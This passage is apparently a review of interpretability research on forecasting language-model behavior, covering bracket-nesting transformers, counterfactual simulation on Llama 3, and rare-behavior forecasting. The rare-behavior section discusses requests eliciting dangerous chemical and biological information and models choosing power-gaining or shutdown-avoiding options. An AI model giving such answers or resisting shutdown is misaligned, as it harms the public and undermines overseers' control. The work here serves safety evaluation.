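The counting rule accepts "())(" because it has two brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule rejects it because one bracket closes too early. The researchers kept such strings out of the training data, then tested the models on 1,000 of them to see which rule each had learned. All the models were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings, but they differed widely on the new ones. Sixty-six models followed the counting rule on every new string, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 percent of the time. The rest fell between these two groups, some very close to one of them. They included 18 one-layer models that classified new strings by the first bracket alone, although they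 didn't rely on this shortcut for familiar strings.

To predict which rule a model would follow, the team looked at its attention on familiar strings only. At the end of a string, some heads attended mostly to the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and others mostly to the remaining positions. Either pattern distinguishes the positions where a string breaks the nesting rule. The team called a head hierarchical if it showed one of these patterns on at least 80 percent of the strings that contained both kinds of position, and predicted that models with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

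Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most of the new strings. But 32 percent of the models that followed the rule had no such head, so the method missed them.

Someone could also forecast a model's behavior from how the team trained it, without looking inside. For example, one-layer models never learned nesting, and two-layer models usually leaned toward it. Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence on models they had set aside. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so guessing scores 0.5.

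| Evidence | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads per layer, and the strength of weight decay, which pushes a model's weights toward zero during training. These settings gave the best forecasts when the researchers had already seen how other models with the same settings behaved. They were almost useless for a new combination of layer count and weight decay, where the attention patterns still helped.

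The comparison leaves out the simplest outside test, which is to run each model on "())(" and a few similar strings. Li and colleagues had to know both rules before they could recognize a hierarchical head, and anyone who knows both rules can write a string that separates them. Their method would be useful when nobody has the new inputs or has thought of them yet. The five general statistics come closer to that situation because they measure properties such as how concentrated the attention is and don't refer to nesting. But to learn which values go with which rule, the team had to know how other models behaved on the new strings.

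The researchers repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions by moving a helping verb to the front. In the training sentences, the first helping verb always belonged to the main clause, so a model could learn to move either the first one or the main clause's. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct question begins with "Does", but moving the first helping verb puts "Doesn't" at the front. Models in which an early head attended to the main clause's verb on familiar sentences were more likely to get new sentences like this right, with a score of 0.76. The models differed essentially only in their random starting points and the order of their training data, so their training settings could not be used to tell them apart.

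### A pattern that predicts a rule without producing it

If the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, removing their attention patterns should make models follow it less. Li and colleagues flattened the attention of every head in the bracket models, so that each token attended equally to all the tokens before it. Models with heads that favored rule-breaking positions then followed the rule less. But most hierarchical heads were what the team called sign-matching heads, which switch between favoring rule-breaking positions and favoring the others, depending on whether the string's last position breaks the rule. Models with these heads followed the rule more closely after the change, so the sign-matching pattern seems to have weakened the nesting behavior that its presence predicted.

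This result depends on how the heads are classified. The researchers found it after sorting heads by their behavior on the new strings, whereas the forecasts were based on behavior on familiar ones. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favoring the rule-breaking positions on the new strings. When the researchers sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablation tended to weaken nesting in models with either type. So the heads that show the surprising effect can be identified only after running the new strings.

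The question models give simpler evidence that a pattern can predict a model's rule without producing it. Ablating the heads that attended to the main verb changed the models' performance on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and the models still got all the familiar sentences right. Other parts of the model may have compensated for the missing heads, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Even so, the researchers didn't need to find the parts that produce the behavior to make the forecast.

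A pattern inside a model can predict which rule the model follows without causing it to follow that rule, if the two have a common cause. Whatever leads a model to learn nesting during training may also give it attention heads that track nesting. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance, where nobody supposes that the hair itself affects the drug.

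### Checking how a model reached its answer

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue that only features a model actually uses can reliably predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs, which seems to conflict with the conclusion above. They mainly tested one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and predicted whether its answer to a particular question would be correct.

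They chose five tasks: picking the right name in sentences like those about Mary and John, judging whether a price falls within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions, and following instructions from a benchmark on unlearning (making a model stop using something it has learned). Each task came in a familiar form and two altered ones, such as prices in another currency format or sentences in another language. The alterations made the model less accurate. On the name task, for example, its accuracy fell from 98 percent to 83 percent in another language and to 71 percent with reworded sentences.

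Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still handles a new question the way it handles familiar ones:

1. Describe how the model solves the familiar task, using intermediate quantities. For names, one such quantity is whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence.
2. Find the directions in activation space that hold this quantity. A program searches for directions that, when their values are copied from one sentence into another, change the answer as the description implies.
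3. Run the model on a new question and record its activations along those directions.
4. Copy them into a set of familiar questions that the model answers correctly.
5. Calculate how often the resulting answers are the ones the description implies.

Suppose the model answers with the first name in a Spanish sentence. If the usual mechanism produced that answer, copying the recorded activations into ten English sentences should make the model choose the first name in those too. If it does so in nine of them, the Spanish answer scores 0.9 and is probably right. If it does so in four, the score is 0.4 and the model probably reached its answer some other way.

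The researchers compared this with two methods that don't require a description of the mechanism. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the tokens in its answer. The other trains a probe on the activations at the last prompt token to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table shows seven of the ten altered settings. Each score is again the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

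| Task and alteration | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence (best of four versions) | Probe on the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency format | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Names, another language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Facts, another language | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
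| Instructions, greater length | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Instructions, reworded | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings, and the researchers report an average improvement of 13.84 percent over earlier methods. Its lead was largest on names and prices, where the researchers understood the mechanism well. On reworded instructions, its lead over the confidence method was smaller than the measurement uncertainty. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers knew little beyond the format, since questions about law and algebra share only the lettered options.

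On ordinary prices, the last-token probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. On a new currency format, the probe fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.86. Testing only on the familiar format would therefore have been misleading about which method to trust. The probe had apparently learned something that accompanied correct answers in the familiar format but not in the new one.

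A fairer test of the argument about causes is to train the same kind of probe on activations from different parts of the model. In five of the ten settings, a probe on activations that hold one of the described quantities clearly beat the last-token probe. On names in another language, for example, it scored 0.81 against 0.61. The two were practically equal on multiple choice and instructions, partly because the last token can lie on the path from the quantity to the answer. On reworded names, a probe on activations outside the described mechanism scored 0.75, higher than the 0.67 for the probe inside it. Some of the advantage of counterfactual simulation therefore comes from the procedure and not just from which activations it uses.

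The procedure also takes more computation and human effort, because it runs the model again for every familiar question in the set and someone has to describe the task's mechanism beforehand. But it needs no examples of wrong answers, which are hard to collect when a model is usually right.

### Whether the two studies contradict each other

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The sign-matching heads did affect the bracket models' answers on new strings, though in the unexpected direction, so they are consistent with the claim that a feature is predictive only if the model uses it. The heads in the question models contradict that claim, unless other parts of those models were compensating for them.

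Huang and colleagues also found the reverse case, in which some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it would be right. They suggest that the model calculates these quantities easily whether or not it answers correctly. In the name task, for instance, a model might reliably identify which name came first and then make its mistake in a later layer. Causal influence therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions, and results from Li and colleagues suggest that it isn't always necessary for them.

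Most of the remaining difference comes from what each team was predicting. Li and colleagues compared many models, so anything that tends to arise alongside a rule during training can help predict that rule. Huang and colleagues compared one model's answers to many questions. The model's training history is the same for every question, so it can't explain why the model gets one right and another wrong. They needed something that varies with the question, such as whether the usual mechanism is operating.

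The teams also made their predictions at different points. Li and colleagues made their forecast without running a model on the new strings, while counterfactual simulation first runs the model on the new question and uses its answer. A user can rely on counterfactual simulation to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, but a researcher can't use it to choose which questions to write. In that respect, Li and colleagues came closer to predicting the result of a constructed input, although they predicted a general rule and not the answer to a particular string.

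### Forecasting rare behavior from outputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make the best case for testing a model from outside. A company might test a model on a thousand requests before releasing it to users who send billions. Behavior that occurs once in 100,000 requests will probably not appear in the test. The researchers noticed that the test is still useful, because a request the model refuses almost every time may have a small, measurable chance of getting a harmful answer.

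They call this chance the request's elicitation probability, and forecast how high it will get among many more requests:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every request in the test.
2. Take the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line that relates a transformed version of these probabilities to the logarithm of the number of requests.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

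The line in the third step amounts to this formula:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−s)

Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds, and C and s are numbers fitted to the test. As n grows, the right side shrinks and Q(n) rises toward 1. In an invented example, suppose that every tenfold increase in requests halves −ln Q:

| Number of requests | −ln Q | Elicitation probability of the worst request |
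|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% |

No request in the first two rows works as often as one time in 50, but the trend implies that among 100,000 requests, one will work more than a third of the time.

The researchers tested the method on requests, written by another language model, for dangerous chemical and biological information. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 percent of cases, and in 72 percent across all combinations of test size, release size and model. A simpler method that fits a bell-shaped curve to all the requests was less accurate. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimating is the more dangerous mistake for a company deciding whether to release a model.

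Most of these forecasts were of the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which the team could calculate without sampling many replies. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose options like gaining power or avoiding shutdown under different developer instructions, but only on artificial questions with two possible answers.

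The method assumes that requests after release are like those in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when they differ, and they note that attackers may change their requests in response to the model. Their forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Each forecast also gives a probability for the worst request without describing that request. For GPT-2 small and ordinary sentences about Mary and John, the method could have estimated how badly the model would do on the hardest of a million such sentences, but it wouldn't have shown that repeating the recipient's name causes trouble.

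### An agent that sometimes ignores the cheese

Researchers have studied one trained agent both by looking inside it and by testing it from outside. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a 3.5-million-parameter network that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner, so knowing how the agent was trained isn't enough to predict which it will do.

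For the outside study, the researchers ran the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A formula using three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time on mazes it hadn't been fitted to, which removes a little over a third of the errors. The distances were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese.

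The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese improved predictions even when the formula already included the number of steps. This distance would not affect an agent that weighed only the length of the walk, so the team concluded that the agent is more likely to pursue cheese that looks close. The researchers also edited some mazes by hand to lengthen the walk without changing any straight-line distance, and the agent became less likely to turn toward the cheese. These mazes were constructed inputs, but the test came from statistics about behavior, not from an explanation of the agent's internals.

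For the internal study, the researchers looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze, and 11 of the channels were active where the cheese was. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze.

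Some of the edits had unexpected results. The team calculated the difference the cheese makes to the layer's activations. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it didn't make the agent more likely to. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than editing all 11 channels did, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too.

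The statistics predicted in which mazes the agent would go to the cheese, while the internal study predicted what would happen when somebody edited the activations. Mini and colleagues didn't use the channels to predict the agent's choice in an unedited maze, so their work can't show which approach predicts that choice better. Somebody could compare the two by recording the 11 channels at the start of each maze, fitting a second formula to those activations, and checking whether it beats 82.4 percent on new mazes. If it did, the channels would contain information about the agent's choice that the three distances leave out.

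### Missing failures and uncounted tries

Published results can overstate how often predictions from internal explanations succeed. Suppose researchers make 100 such predictions and 30 come true. If they publish all 30 successes but only 10 of the 70 failures, a reader will see 30 successes in 40 cases and conclude that the method works 75 percent of the time.

Nobody knows how much selective reporting affects the evidence on constructed inputs, because there is no list of the predictions that researchers tried and dropped, but there are reasons to expect some effect. Getting a model to label a whale as a shark by adding a baseball to the picture is a memorable result, while it is hard to write a paper about a picture that keeps the label "whale". That failure is also hard to interpret, since the explanation could be wrong or the baseball too small. Researchers also often choose circuits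 to study because they look simple, as the team that traced the bracket-closing model did, so even a complete record of their predictions would describe the easier cases.

Some failures are published. In their review of causal methods, Lee and colleagues list several kinds: editing a feature changes behaviors it wasn't supposed to affect, the same edit works on one input but not on a similar one, or several features all seem to control one behavior. In one case they cite, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, no longer worked when the model read ordinary web text. These are mostly failed edits, and the literature reports far fewer failed predictions about how an unedited model will behave on a new input. One such prediction was that GPT-2 small would strike out both names, and its failure became known partly because a second team later checked it.

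The other gap in the record is that researchers rarely give a search without the explanation the same time and the same number of tries, and the team that found the confusing name sentences didn't do so either. Where people have counted, the alternative can look strong. About 4 percent of the strings that Gurnee and colleagues tried badly disrupted Claude's character count, so somebody who tried 50 at random would have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one:

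chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.04)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87

Knowing how the attention heads work spared the researchers that search, but the time they spent on learning it belongs in the comparison too.

Outside testing has also found weaknesses that people now hope to find by looking inside models. Lee and colleagues describe models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. By changing the inputs and watching the outputs, researchers discovered that such models could often answer correctly after reading only one of the two sentences, which meant that the training data contained shortcuts. This search took a good deal of trial and error. Lee and colleagues suggest that internal methods might have found the shortcuts more directly, but nobody has run the two searches side by side.

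### An experiment that would settle more

A direct comparison would have to fix both problems at once. It could work like this:

1. Draw the models and tasks at random from a long list, so that nobody can choose the ones with simple mechanisms.
2. Give one team the model's outputs and its internals, and another team only the outputs. Allow both the same number of hours, the same computing budget and the same number of runs.
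3. Give a third team the outputs and an explanation that was written for a different model. If it does as well as the first team, the explanation was helping only by suggesting ideas.
4. Have each team write new inputs and matching controls, and record the exact output it expects and how confident it is, before anyone runs them.
5. Have each team also make forecasts for the inputs that the others wrote.
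6. Let an outside group run everything on the unmodified models and publish every result.

The teams exchange inputs in the fifth step because a team could otherwise improve its record by writing only inputs whose outputs it is sure about. A simple penalty for each forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the expected output appeared and 0 if it didn't. A team that says 90 percent gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A team that always says 50 percent gets 0.25 each time, which is much worse than being confident and right but much better than being confident and wrong.

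The experiment would also have to be fairly large. If the team with access to the model's internals were right 60 percent of the time and the other team 40 percent, each would need to make about 100 independent predictions to show the difference reliably. Ten predictions about one circuit aren't independent, because a single mistake in the explanation could make them all wrong. Tracing one simple circuit in a sparse model takes a person about a day, so 100 circuits would take one researcher several months, and far longer in an ordinary language model.
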